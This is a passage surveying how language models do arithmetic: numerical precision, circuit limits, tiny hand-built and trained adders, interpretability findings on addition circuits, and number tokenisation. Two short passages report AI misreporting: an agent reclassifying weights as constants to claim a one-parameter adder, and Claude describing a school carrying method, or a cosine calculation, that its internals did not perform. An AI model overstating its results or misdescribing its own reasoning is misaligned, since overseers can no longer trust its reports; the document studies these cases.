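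### What training has to reach

Jiao and colleagues divide the error of a trained network into three parts. One comes from the limits of the network, one from learning on a finite sample, and one from training that stops short of the best fit to that sample. In practice, none is likely to be exactly zero. A language model's loss also can't reach zero, because softmax always gives the wrong tokens some probability.

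A model can get every answer right without its loss reaching zero. If it always picks the most probable token, it gets a digit wrong only when another token is at least as probable as the right one, so the right one has a probability of 0.5 or less. The loss on that digit is then at least −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If the average loss per digit is 0.001, at most about 0.14 per cent of digits and 1.2 per cent of eight-digit answers can be wrong.

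A model can have a tiny average loss and still fail on every example of a rare kind. When two random numbers are added, a given column has a one-in-ten chance of totalling nine, which lets an incoming carry pass through it. There is a one-in-a-million chance that six given columns in a row all total nine and let a carry run through them. Training might include hardly any such examples, and getting them all wrong would barely change the model's average loss.

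### How much precision eight digits need

A model that holds its answer as one quantity must compute it very precisely to get every digit right. If such a model computes 29,617,238 with an error of up to 1 per cent, the result lies between about 29.32 million and 29.91 million, so only the leading "29" is certain. Rounding is guaranteed to give all eight digits correctly only if the error is below half a unit, which is about 1.7 parts in 100 million.

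Models usually store their internal values in much coarser formats. One of the most common is bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal ones. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but only some of the larger ones. Near 29.6 million, neighbouring values are 131,072 apart, and the closest one to the right answer is 29,622,272. Even if the calculation were perfect, storing the result in this format would lose the last five digits.

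A 32-bit floating-point number is more precise, but it can represent every whole number exactly only up to 16,777,216. It can't exactly represent 120,758,121, the largest square in the folding example above. The network that is exact in theory would therefore need a more precise format or a way to split the number up.

A vector has hundreds or thousands of entries, so a model could store many copies of the same quantity and average them, but precision improves slowly as copies are added. If the errors were independent, averaging 4,096 copies would reduce the error 64-fold, which adds fewer than two decimal digits. A model gains much more precision by storing different parts of the number in different entries, but it then no longer represents the number as a single quantity.

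Kreitner and colleagues describe the same problem in xVal, which represents a number as one learned vector multiplied by the number's value. Language models repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard size, which tends to erase that multiplier. xVal therefore squeezes all its inputs into the range from −5 to 5, so it can't represent both very large and very small numbers precisely.

When a number is represented as a single quantity, its last digit is the hardest to compute. The last digit runs through all ten values each time the number rises by ten, so its graph over the numbers up to 100 million is a sawtooth with ten million teeth. A smooth curve fitted to scattered examples would miss the teeth and settle near 4.5, the average of the ten digits. Folding can produce that many teeth in about 25 steps, but each fold doubles the slope, so 25 folds multiply any input error by more than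 33 million.

The last digit of a product is easy to find from the separate digits of the two numbers. For 4,738 × 6,251 it depends only on 8 × 1, and a table of 100 entries covers every case. If the ten possible digits are evenly spaced on a scale, the right one is still the closest after an error of up to 5 per cent of the scale. Rounding error in bfloat16 is at most 0.4 per cent, so even this low-precision format is accurate enough for choosing among ten digits.

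FoNE, another encoding that Kreitner and colleagues examined, stores a number as positions on several circles, like the Fourier features that researchers have found in trained models. It reads the answer one digit at a time by choosing the closest of ten codes. Adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles on each circle, with no separate carrying step. Multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues proved that each part of a product's code depends on many parts of both factors' codes.

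### Circuits and numerical precision

Separate digits solve the storage problem, but the model still has to combine them in a fixed number of layers. Complexity theorists study what circuits of simple gates can compute under the same limit. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed depth and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1.

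Adding two numbers belongs to AC⁰, despite the carries. A carry enters a column if some column to its right totals at least ten and every column in between totals at least nine. In 999 + 1, the ones column produces a carry and the next two columns pass it on. A circuit can check every column where a carry could start at once, instead of working through the columns in order.

Multiplication is harder because it involves counting. In 10,001 × 10,101 = 101,020,101, the first, third and fifth digits of the first factor are 1, 0 and 1, and the "02" in the middle of the answer counts the ones. Fixed-depth circuits of moderate size can't count like this with only AND, OR and NOT gates, but they can do it easily with threshold gates.

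Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, extended these results to transformers. They assumed that the number of layers is fixed and that each token holds a few digits, as in real models. In one version of the analysis, each internal value has a small fixed number of bits. In the other, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, and they treat 32-bit numbers as its practical counterpart. The table shows the model size each task requires as the numbers get longer.

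| Task | Small fixed number of bits | Logarithmic number of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Add two n-digit numbers | grows at most as n² | constant |
| Add many n-digit numbers | faster than any power of n | constant |
| Multiply two n-digit numbers | faster than any power of n | grows at most as n² |

The reason is that a single unit with few bits can't hold the intermediate results. When two n-digit numbers are multiplied by the school method, one column can total as much as 81n before any carry. For four-digit factors that is 324, and bfloat16 represents every whole number only up to 256. The number of bits needed to hold such a total grows only with the logarithm of n, which is roughly why a logarithmic number of bits is enough.

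These results concern ever longer numbers, so they don't give the length at which a particular model must fail. To look for the effect in practice, Feng and colleagues trained small transformers of three and five layers in 32-bit format and in the 16-bit format bfloat16, each on 51.2 million problems. Accuracy on adding two numbers stayed above 94 per cent in both formats at up to 32 digits. When adding three binary numbers, the 16-bit models' accuracy declined sharply between 7 and 10 digits, while the 32-bit models stayed accurate. On decimal multiplication, the accuracy of the 16-bit models dropped markedly at three digits for those with three layers and at four digits for those with five.

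The pattern matches the theory, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The coarser format also makes training less precise, so the 16-bit models may have failed to learn weights that would have worked.

Another test used Llama 3.1 8B, first in its usual bfloat16 and then with its weights compressed to four bits. Accuracy on sums of three numbers fell by nearly 20 per cent as the numbers grew longer. This is good practical evidence that compression harms arithmetic, but it supports the theory only indirectly, because the compression method shortens the stored weights, while the theorems concern the values passing through the network.

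### Very small exact adders

In 2026 a public contest showed how few parameters a transformer needs for exact addition. Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest transformer they could that adds two ten-digit numbers. Their models had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, respectively. He then opened a leaderboard, AdderBoard, on which entries must get at least 99 per cent of 10,000 random sums right, along with ten edge cases such as the longest carries. The program around the model has to be generic, so the model itself must do the adding.

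| Model | How its weights were set | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-designed adder, October 2026 | by design | 5 | 100% |
| Smallest hand-coded AdderBoard entry, April 2026 | by design | 10 | 100% |
| *MicroAdder*, March 2026 | by training | 57 | 100% |
| Smallest trained AdderBoard entry, April 2026 | by training | 62 | 100% |
| First Codex model | by training | 1,644 | 99.04% |

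Ganesan (2026) reports in *Infinity Machine* that an AI research agent designed the five-parameter adder in one eight-minute run that cost $1.05. In the next session, the agent moved four of the weights into the program as constants and claimed that the adder had only one parameter. A stricter count put the total back at five. Parameter counts in this contest generally make models look smaller than they are, because the rules count shared weights once and leave out fixed position codes.

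The blog post *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a 36-parameter entry that holds the whole sum in a single value. Its attention layer multiplies each digit by its power of ten and adds the results. To write each digit, the model compares what remains of that value with ten candidates and picks the closest. The value needs 11 decimal digits, and a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven, so the model runs in 64-bit format to keep the sum exact. The post's author doubts that training could ever find this solution, partly because hardly anyone trains in that format.

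The trained model with 57 parameters in *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) works digit by digit instead. It represents the ten digits as points on an arc of a circle, about 7.7 degrees apart, and chooses each output digit by comparing the result with those points. The model writes the lowest digit first, which makes carries easy to recover from the digits it has already written. Subtracting the written digit from the sum of the two input digits in its column gives 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry, and 0 or −1 if it didn't. This wide gap lets the model detect carries despite considerable noise. Ganesan's five-parameter design also gets its carries only by using its own output as input.

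Zarechnev's training runs are the clearest evidence that training can go beyond an approximation and produce exact answers. In a typical run, the model soon gets more than half of the individual digits right but almost no complete sums. After 20,000 to 40,000 steps, the share of exact answers rises from near zero to over 90 per cent within a few thousand steps, and it later settles at 100. Whether a run made this jump depended heavily on the choice and timing of examples. Only about one run in ten did in an earlier setup, where 30 per cent of the examples focused on carries and the training program removed them once the model got more than 90 per cent of digits right. When Zarechnev raised the share to 80 per cent and phased these examples out on a fixed schedule instead, all three runs of a 74-parameter version made the jump.

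A perfect score on 10,010 sums does not prove that a model always adds correctly, because there are about 10²⁰ possible pairs. If a model makes no errors on 10,000 random sums, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 0.03 per cent. If the model is hand-coded, we can go further and check its design.

Training is much less reliable for multiplication. According to the University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication*, models with 2 to 12 layers all stayed below 1 per cent accuracy at multiplying two four-digit numbers under standard training. Feng and colleagues had proved that a transformer of fixed depth and moderate width can multiply exactly, so the most likely explanation is that suitable weights exist but training failed to find them.

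## What happens inside trained models when they add

Training sets the weights that let Claude or Llama answer 36 + 59, so researchers have to work out the method from the finished network. They have done this in most detail for sums of two small numbers. Models seem to combine a rough estimate of the total with precise information about its last digit, which together can give an exact answer.

### How researchers look inside

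The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's internal vectors. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama 3 8B to read the answer to problems such as 226 − 68. The probes were accurate only on the vector at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. The model therefore seems to form the answer in the second half of its layers, but a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

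To find out what a model does use, researchers interfere with it. In an ablation, they switch off a component by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many problems, and check whether the answers get worse. In activation patching, they copy a component's output from one problem into another. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on 21 + 17 and stored what each component produced. They then ran it on 226 − 68 with one component's output replaced by the stored version, and measured the effect on both answers:

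E = ½ [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

P is the probability of an answer before the swap and P\* is the probability after it. If the swap doubles the probability of 38 and halves that of 158, both fractions equal 1 and so does E. A component with no part in the calculation has an E of about zero.

Very few attention heads scored highly. Six were enough for addition in Llama 3 8B, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads do the same job for all four basic operations. One copies the first number to the equals sign, another copies the operator, and the third copies the second number. The feed-forward layers from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside these components with averages, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance, measured by the logit of the right answer.

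A feed-forward layer has thousands of units called neurons. Each adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds to the input. Neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore trained a substitute for the feed-forward layers of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The substitute has 30 million units called features. Few are active at once, and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers traced which features increased the activity of which others on the way to an answer, then checked the resulting diagram by suppressing features in the original model.

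### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues labelled the arithmetic features by giving the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, they found two main parallel paths.

One path estimates the total. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for totals near 92. The other path computes only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds one for totals ending in 5.

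The candidates ending in 5 are ten apart (85, 95, 105 and so on), so an estimate that is off by less than 5 always leads to the right one. Here the estimate of 92 is off by 3, and the closest candidate is 95, so the two paths together give the exact answer. They also avoid the carry, because a total near 92 already includes the carried ten.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in the addition table that children memorise. A network has to use such intermediate steps because a simple unit can't detect a particular total directly. Such a unit adds a contribution from each number and fires when the result is above zero. If it fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the four contributions sum to more than zero. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so the unit must also fire for at least one of them, though neither totals 5. Separate units for particular pairs avoid this problem.

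When the researchers interfered with the model, the results roughly matched the diagram. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Claude confidently answer 98, which has the same tens digit as before and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92.

The feature for 6 and 9 also appeared in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude has to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. If Claude were only recalling the year from past citations, the swap would not have changed the prediction in this way.

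The evidence is strong for the cases Lindsey and colleagues present, but they chose those cases because the method worked. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model does.

### Claude's explanation of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. When they traced how Claude had produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as when it was given the sum alone, some for the answer's approximate size and others for its last digit.

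Claude's explanation is partly right, since the model does have something like a stored result for 6 and 9. But Claude said the tens digit came from adding the tens column with a carry, while in the trace it comes from an estimate of the whole total. The trace is incomplete and can't rule out a carry somewhere in the network, but the traced paths were enough to produce 95 without one.

The likely reason is that a model learns to explain sums from text in which people describe the school method but, as Anthropic points out, has to learn to add "in its head" without any such hints. Claude's answer to the sum was still correct and came from a real calculation. When Claude gave the cosine of a large number, Anthropic found no sign of the calculation it claimed to have done.

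Other research suggests that this gap is common. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) notes that models' explanations of their decisions are often plausible but may have nothing to do with the computation behind them, and tests whether further training can fix this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets several conditions for real self-knowledge. One is that the model's description must be accurate, and Claude's account of 36 + 59 is not.

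### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons instead of trained features, and covered all four basic operations. They used Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, with numbers up to 300. In Llama 3 8B, they needed only 200 neurons in each of the later feed-forward layers, about 1.5 per cent of each layer's neurons, to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern, and many then raise the logits of answers that fit it. The researchers call each such neuron a heuristic and the collection a "bag of heuristics".

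| Type of rule | When the neuron responds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number in the problem, or the answer, lies in an interval | answers from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | a number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | the first number is even |
| Digit pattern | certain digits stand in certain places | 1 in the hundreds and 2 in the ones |
| Equal numbers | both numbers are the same | raises 0 in subtraction |
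| Several results | the answer belongs to a small set (division only) | answers 4, 5 and 7 |

When the model computes 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron in layer 24 responds strongly because the answer lies between 150 and 180. It raises the logits of all the numbers in that range, so it can't determine the answer alone. If a second neuron raised the logits of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158, 168 and 178 would satisfy the first two rules, and only 158 would satisfy all three. The second and third neurons are hypothetical, but Nikankin and colleagues found both types of rule. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, each adding a little to the logit of 158.

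To test how well these rules describe the network, the researchers compared each neuron's strongest responses with the problems that fit a given rule. A neuron matched a rule if the overlap was at least 60 per cent, and 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. The test is less strict for broad rules. Half of all problems have an even first number, for example, so a neuron that responded at random would already overlap with that rule by about 50 per cent.

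Switching neurons off provides better evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by 29 percentage points on average, from 95 per cent. Accuracy fell less on problems that didn't fit it. Accuracy on the problems that did fit didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer and partly because neurons don't respond to every problem that fits their rule. In another test, switching off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from other rules.

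Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The model had rules for the problems it got wrong, and on average slightly more of the neurons applied to them. But together those neurons did less to raise the logit of the correct answer. Errors of this kind come from weak support for the correct answer, whereas a pupil using the school method usually makes an error by getting a step wrong or leaving one out.

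Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of rules developed gradually, but rules of this kind already accounted for most of the correct answers at step 23,000. The researchers found no sign of a different method that the model later dropped.

### The same neurons in code and word problems

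A collection of rules might depend on how someone writes the problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared how Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models handled arithmetic written as bare problems, Python code and word problems. On 2,520 multiplication problems with answers below 1,000, Llama 3 8B got 75 per cent right as bare problems, 97 per cent as code and 65 per cent as word problems.

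Even so, many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. Switching off this shared group quickly ruined the models' arithmetic, while switching off an equal number of random neurons had little effect. Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved as code or as a word problem but not as a bare sum, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication.

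They concluded that the formats use one set of neurons and that failures come from how strongly those neurons respond. The first conclusion is well supported. The repair rate is weaker evidence for the second, because both runs used the same two numbers and many of these neurons directly raise the logit of the answer. Copying their activity therefore partly copies in the correct answer. The neurons' roles also varied somewhat across formats. For addition, 54 per cent of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31 per cent.

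### Numbers on circles

A remainder can be represented as a position on a circle, just as a clock face shows 3:00 and 15:00 at the same point. A Fourier feature stores a number this way, on a circle with a fixed period. With a period of 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 share one point, which records only that the last digit is 6. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found that such features affect models' answers to sums. Its experiments mainly used a version of GPT-2 with extra training on addition.

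Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same code in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, none of which had extra training on arithmetic. They approximated the internal vector of a number a with one straight line and four circles:

h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a matrix fitted to the model's vectors. A line plus one circle forms a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and the version with four circles is called a generalised helix. The line represents a number's size, and the circles represent its remainders.

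They tested the formula by patching. In GPT-J, they replaced the real vector for a number with the fitted helix and measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer. At the best layer, the real vector raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and the circles without the line by 6.83. A polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. Most of the information GPT-J uses for addition therefore seems to lie on the circles.

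Adding on a circle means adding angles, as in the FoNE encoding. On the circle of period 10, each unit is 36 degrees. The 6 of 36 is at 216 degrees and the 9 of 59 at 324 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on very small networks, and describe four stages in GPT-J:

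1. The positions of the two numbers hold a helix for each number.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the total.
4. Feed-forward layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads turn that helix into logits for the answer.

The third stage is the least certain. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the layers use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not find this calculation in the network. The helix for the total also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use. The helix fit less well for some other tasks, including whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5.

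Representing numbers on circles still makes sense as a way to add accurately. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the circles to decimal digits, and compare a single line to a slide rule, on which neighbouring numbers are easy to confuse. Their preliminary tests suggested that GPT-J would be much less accurate if it added using only the line.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies specific neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to add. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers, rather than counting around a 12-month cycle. It uses the same neurons for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

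The key step for all these tasks is in layer 18, where 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total, do most of the adding. When Feucht and colleagues set them to zero, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95 to 24 per cent. When they instead switched off all the other neurons in the layer's feed-forward part, accuracy was still 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account by the same researchers, uses 6 + 8 to show how the groups split the calculation.

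| Period | 6 becomes | 8 becomes | Remainder of the total | Angles on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° + 0° = 0° |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 72° + 216° = 288° |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 216° + 288° = 504°, or 144° |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 108° + 144° = 252° |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 43.2° + 57.6° = 100.8° |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 21.6° + 28.8° = 50.4° |

The three smallest circles show that the total is even and ends in 4, but the larger circles are needed to distinguish 4 from 14 or 24. A perfectly precise circle of period 100 could identify every total below 100 alone, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 14 into 13 or 15. The circle of period 2 separates neighbouring numbers more clearly because it puts odd and even numbers on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons for odd and even totals, probability moved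 from the right answer to its neighbours.

The neurons also partly resolve the question that Kantamneni and Tegmark left open. Llama's gated feed-forward layers can multiply two signals. In the questions about hours, one side of a neuron with period 5 responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other side responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Their product is large for six hours after 15:00, where the total, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. Each neuron in a group then adds a vector with a fixed direction, scaled by the neuron's response, and the sum of these vectors points to the correct remainder on the circle. In ordinary sums, both sides of every neuron respond to both numbers, so the role of each side is harder to see.

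Feucht and colleagues confirmed the shared step by copying activity between tasks. When they copied the relevant part of the model's state from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. Sometimes it answered 114, which has the same remainder as 14 on each of these circles. When the model named the wrong month, as it did for "twenty months after October", the copied state still gave the correct total in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but made an error when converting the total to a month.

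The evidence has some gaps. To control the answers by moving the model's state along the circles, Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". Keeping only the 28 neurons caused errors mainly when both numbers were large, so the set is probably missing some neurons with long periods. The researchers studied one model in depth and did not examine how it converts 14 to February.

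Finding circles in a model's number vectors isn't enough to show that the model uses them to add. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every language model they checked. They found the same patterns in simple counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text as a transformer. Its period-10 pattern was stronger than the transformer's, but a linear classifier couldn't read the last digit from its vectors at all. The average vectors for the ten last digits were far apart, which produced the pattern, but the vectors for individual numbers were so scattered that the ten groups overlapped. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching and Feucht and colleagues' ablations avoid this problem by changing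 the circles, or the neurons behind them, and observing the effect on answers.

### An algorithm, a set of rules or a sharpened estimate

Researchers' descriptions of these findings seem to conflict. Kantamneni and Tegmark say models use a definite algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues say that models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation, and that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues describe a model that estimates the sum, computes its last digit exactly, and combines the two at the end.

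Some of this conflict comes from looking at the same neurons in different ways. Viewed alone, a neuron that responds to totals ending in 4 is a heuristic, but viewed as part of a group with period 10 that covers all the last digits, it belongs to a procedure for adding remainders. The counts in Llama 3 8B fit this reading. Among the shared neurons that Naganna and colleagues classified for bare addition problems, there were 808 matches for digit patterns in the answer, 596 for its remainders and 387 for its ranges. Digit patterns and remainders play the same role as the small circles, while ranges give the rough size.

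Researchers disagree mainly about how complete the procedure is. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that don't respond to some problems they should respond to, and right answers that depend on enough weak contributions adding up, whereas an algorithm should treat every sum in its range alike. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's test on sums of two numbers below 100, Llama 3.1 8B got 98 per cent right and GPT-J got 80.5 per cent, while a program that added remainders correctly would get 100 per cent. Models may also reach different solutions. When Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on sums with single-token answers, the codes they learned depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

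For short sums, "an estimate sharpened by remainders" fits the most evidence. It covers the two paths in Claude and the ranges and remainders in Llama. It also explains how a model can be exact without calculating the whole total precisely, since each part needs to be accurate only to within half the gap between the answers that the other parts leave possible. Nikankin and colleagues are right that the parts are uneven, but uneven parts can still make up a procedure that usually works. Sasaki and colleagues make a similar point about comparing quantities, noting that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

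This description also predicts two kinds of mistakes. If the model gets the last digit right but its estimate of the size is too far off, the answer should be off by ten, such as 85 or 105 instead of 95. If it gets the remainder after division by 100 right but the hundreds wrong, the answer should be off by a multiple of 100. Levy and Geva found both kinds of errors in Llama 3 8B. They did not trace those errors through the network, so the match supports the description but doesn't prove it.

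### The limit to numbers in one token

Almost all of this evidence concerns numbers that fit into a single token. Nikankin and colleagues, Naganna and colleagues, and Kantamneni and Tegmark all used only problems whose answers were one token, which in Llama 3 means a total below 1,000. Most of the experiments also included only problems the model got right, so they explain its successes better than its failures. The models are also old or small by current standards. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the newest and the only commercial one, dates from October 2024.

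Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model with one token per digit might work differently, because the school method depends on having separate digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark make the same point about Google's Gemma 2 9B, which reads numbers digit by digit and must also have some way to combine the digits. The same problem arises even for Llama 3 in a sum such as 8,302,080 + 3,529,456, because each number takes up several tokens. The model has to match the right groups of digits and pass carries between them, and neither the circles nor the bag of heuristics explains how it does that.

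## How tokenisers cut up numbers

Llama 3's tokeniser splits 8302080 into three tokens (830, 208 and 0), while Gemma 2's splits it into seven, one for each digit. The developers chose the tokeniser before training the model. Early tokenisers had no special rule for digits and split a number according to how often its parts appeared in a sample of text, so two numbers of the same length could be split quite differently.

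### Byte-pair encoding

Most language models use a tokeniser built by byte-pair encoding, which Singh and Strouse describe. The vocabulary starts with single characters (strictly, bytes, the units in which computers store text). A program counts how often each pair of tokens appears side by side in a large sample of text, adds the most common pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and joins that pair wherever it occurs. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To split new text, the tokeniser starts with single characters and makes the same joins in the same order.

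Suppose the sample contains the number 1945 four times, 1965 three times and 2145 twice.

| Number | Occurrences | Start | After one merge | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 4 | 1 9 4 5 | 19 4 5 | 19 45 | 1945 |
| 1965 | 3 | 1 9 6 5 | 19 6 5 | 19 6 5 | 19 6 5 |
| 2145 | 2 | 2 1 4 5 | 2 1 4 5 | 2 1 45 | 2 1 45 |

The tokeniser merges digits according to how often they appear together, regardless of arithmetic. The digits 1 and 9 appear together seven times, so they merge first. Then 4 and 5 merge, with six occurrences, followed by 19 and 45, with four. The finished tokeniser has a single token for 1945, but it splits 1946 into 19, 4 and 6, splits 1845 into 1, 8 and 45, and leaves 8326 as four separate digits.

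The same thing happened on a large scale in GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the software engineer Buckley (2024), common numbers got their own tokens, including small numbers, the years from 1930 to 2020, and 10000. Nearly all three-digit multiples of ten had a token, but many other three-digit strings did not. Singh and Strouse give the example of 710, which had a token, and 711, which didn't. Fu and colleagues count 819 single-token numbers from 0 to 999 in GPT-2, so the other 181 were split into two or more tokens.

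Buckley points out that a model with such a vocabulary has to relearn the rules of arithmetic for different kinds of pieces, some of which are rare in its training text. It may memorise many separate results instead.

Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, proposes a measure of this irregularity. It takes all the digit strings of one length in a text and calculates the entropy of the ways in which the tokeniser cuts them:

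H = −Σₚ (nₚ/N) log₂(nₚ/N)

N is the number of strings, and nₚ is the number that follow cutting pattern p. If the tokeniser cuts every four-digit number the same way, H is 0. If it cuts half of them into 2 + 2 digits and half into 3 + 1, H is 1.

### Two regular schemes

Developers removed the irregularity by using a fixed rule to divide the text into chunks before byte-pair encoding. No token may cross the edge of a chunk. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is also why even a very common pair of words such as "New York" can't normally become one token.

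If the rule isolates every digit, the model has ten number tokens. Google's PaLM, the first two generations of Llama, and Mistral's early models used this digit-level tokenisation. If the rule allows groups of up to three digits, the model has 1,110 number tokens: 10 strings of one digit, 100 of two and 1,000 of three. The strings 7, 07 and 007 are three different tokens. OpenAI adopted three-digit tokenisation with GPT-3.5, and Meta switched to it with Llama 3.

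Some tokenisers split numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from either the left or the right. GPT-4's tokeniser starts from the left, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7. Starting from the right splits it where people would put a comma, into 1 and 337. Altıntaş and colleagues note that thousands are a natural unit in mathematics but less so in dates.

Trinity Large, a recent open-weight model from Arcee with 400 billion parameters, groups digits from the end of a number. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, say they chose this grouping because Singh and Strouse had found that it improves arithmetic. Their first grouping rule was so slow on long runs of digits that a document could take minutes to process. The replacement cuts any run at 510 digits, separates one or two leading digits where necessary, and divides the rest into threes.

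Both schemes are still in use. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen among the models that split numbers into single digits, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT models among those with a token for every string of one to three digits.

| Model | Year | Scheme | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | three-digit, left-to-right grouping | Buckley |
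| GPT-4o | 2024 | three-digit, left-to-right grouping | Buckley |
| Claude 3 and 3.5 | 2024 | three-digit, right-to-left grouping (inferred) | Buckley |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | one token for every number up to 999 | Fu and colleagues |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 2025 | three-digit | *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | digit-level | *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | digit-level | Baeumel and colleagues |
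| Trinity Large | 2026 | three-digit, right-to-left grouping | Sirovatka and colleagues |

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's tokeniser, so Buckley inferred the grouping from the model's replies. He asked Claude 3 to copy "1000" and limited the length of the reply. With a limit of one token he got nothing, with two he got "1", and with three he got "1000". The reply therefore seems to consist of an unknown opening token, then 1, then 000. If the tokeniser grouped digits in threes from the left, "100" would have come first. This may not apply to current models, because the programmer Willison (2026) noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 appears to have a different tokeniser from its predecessors.

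### The cost of each scheme

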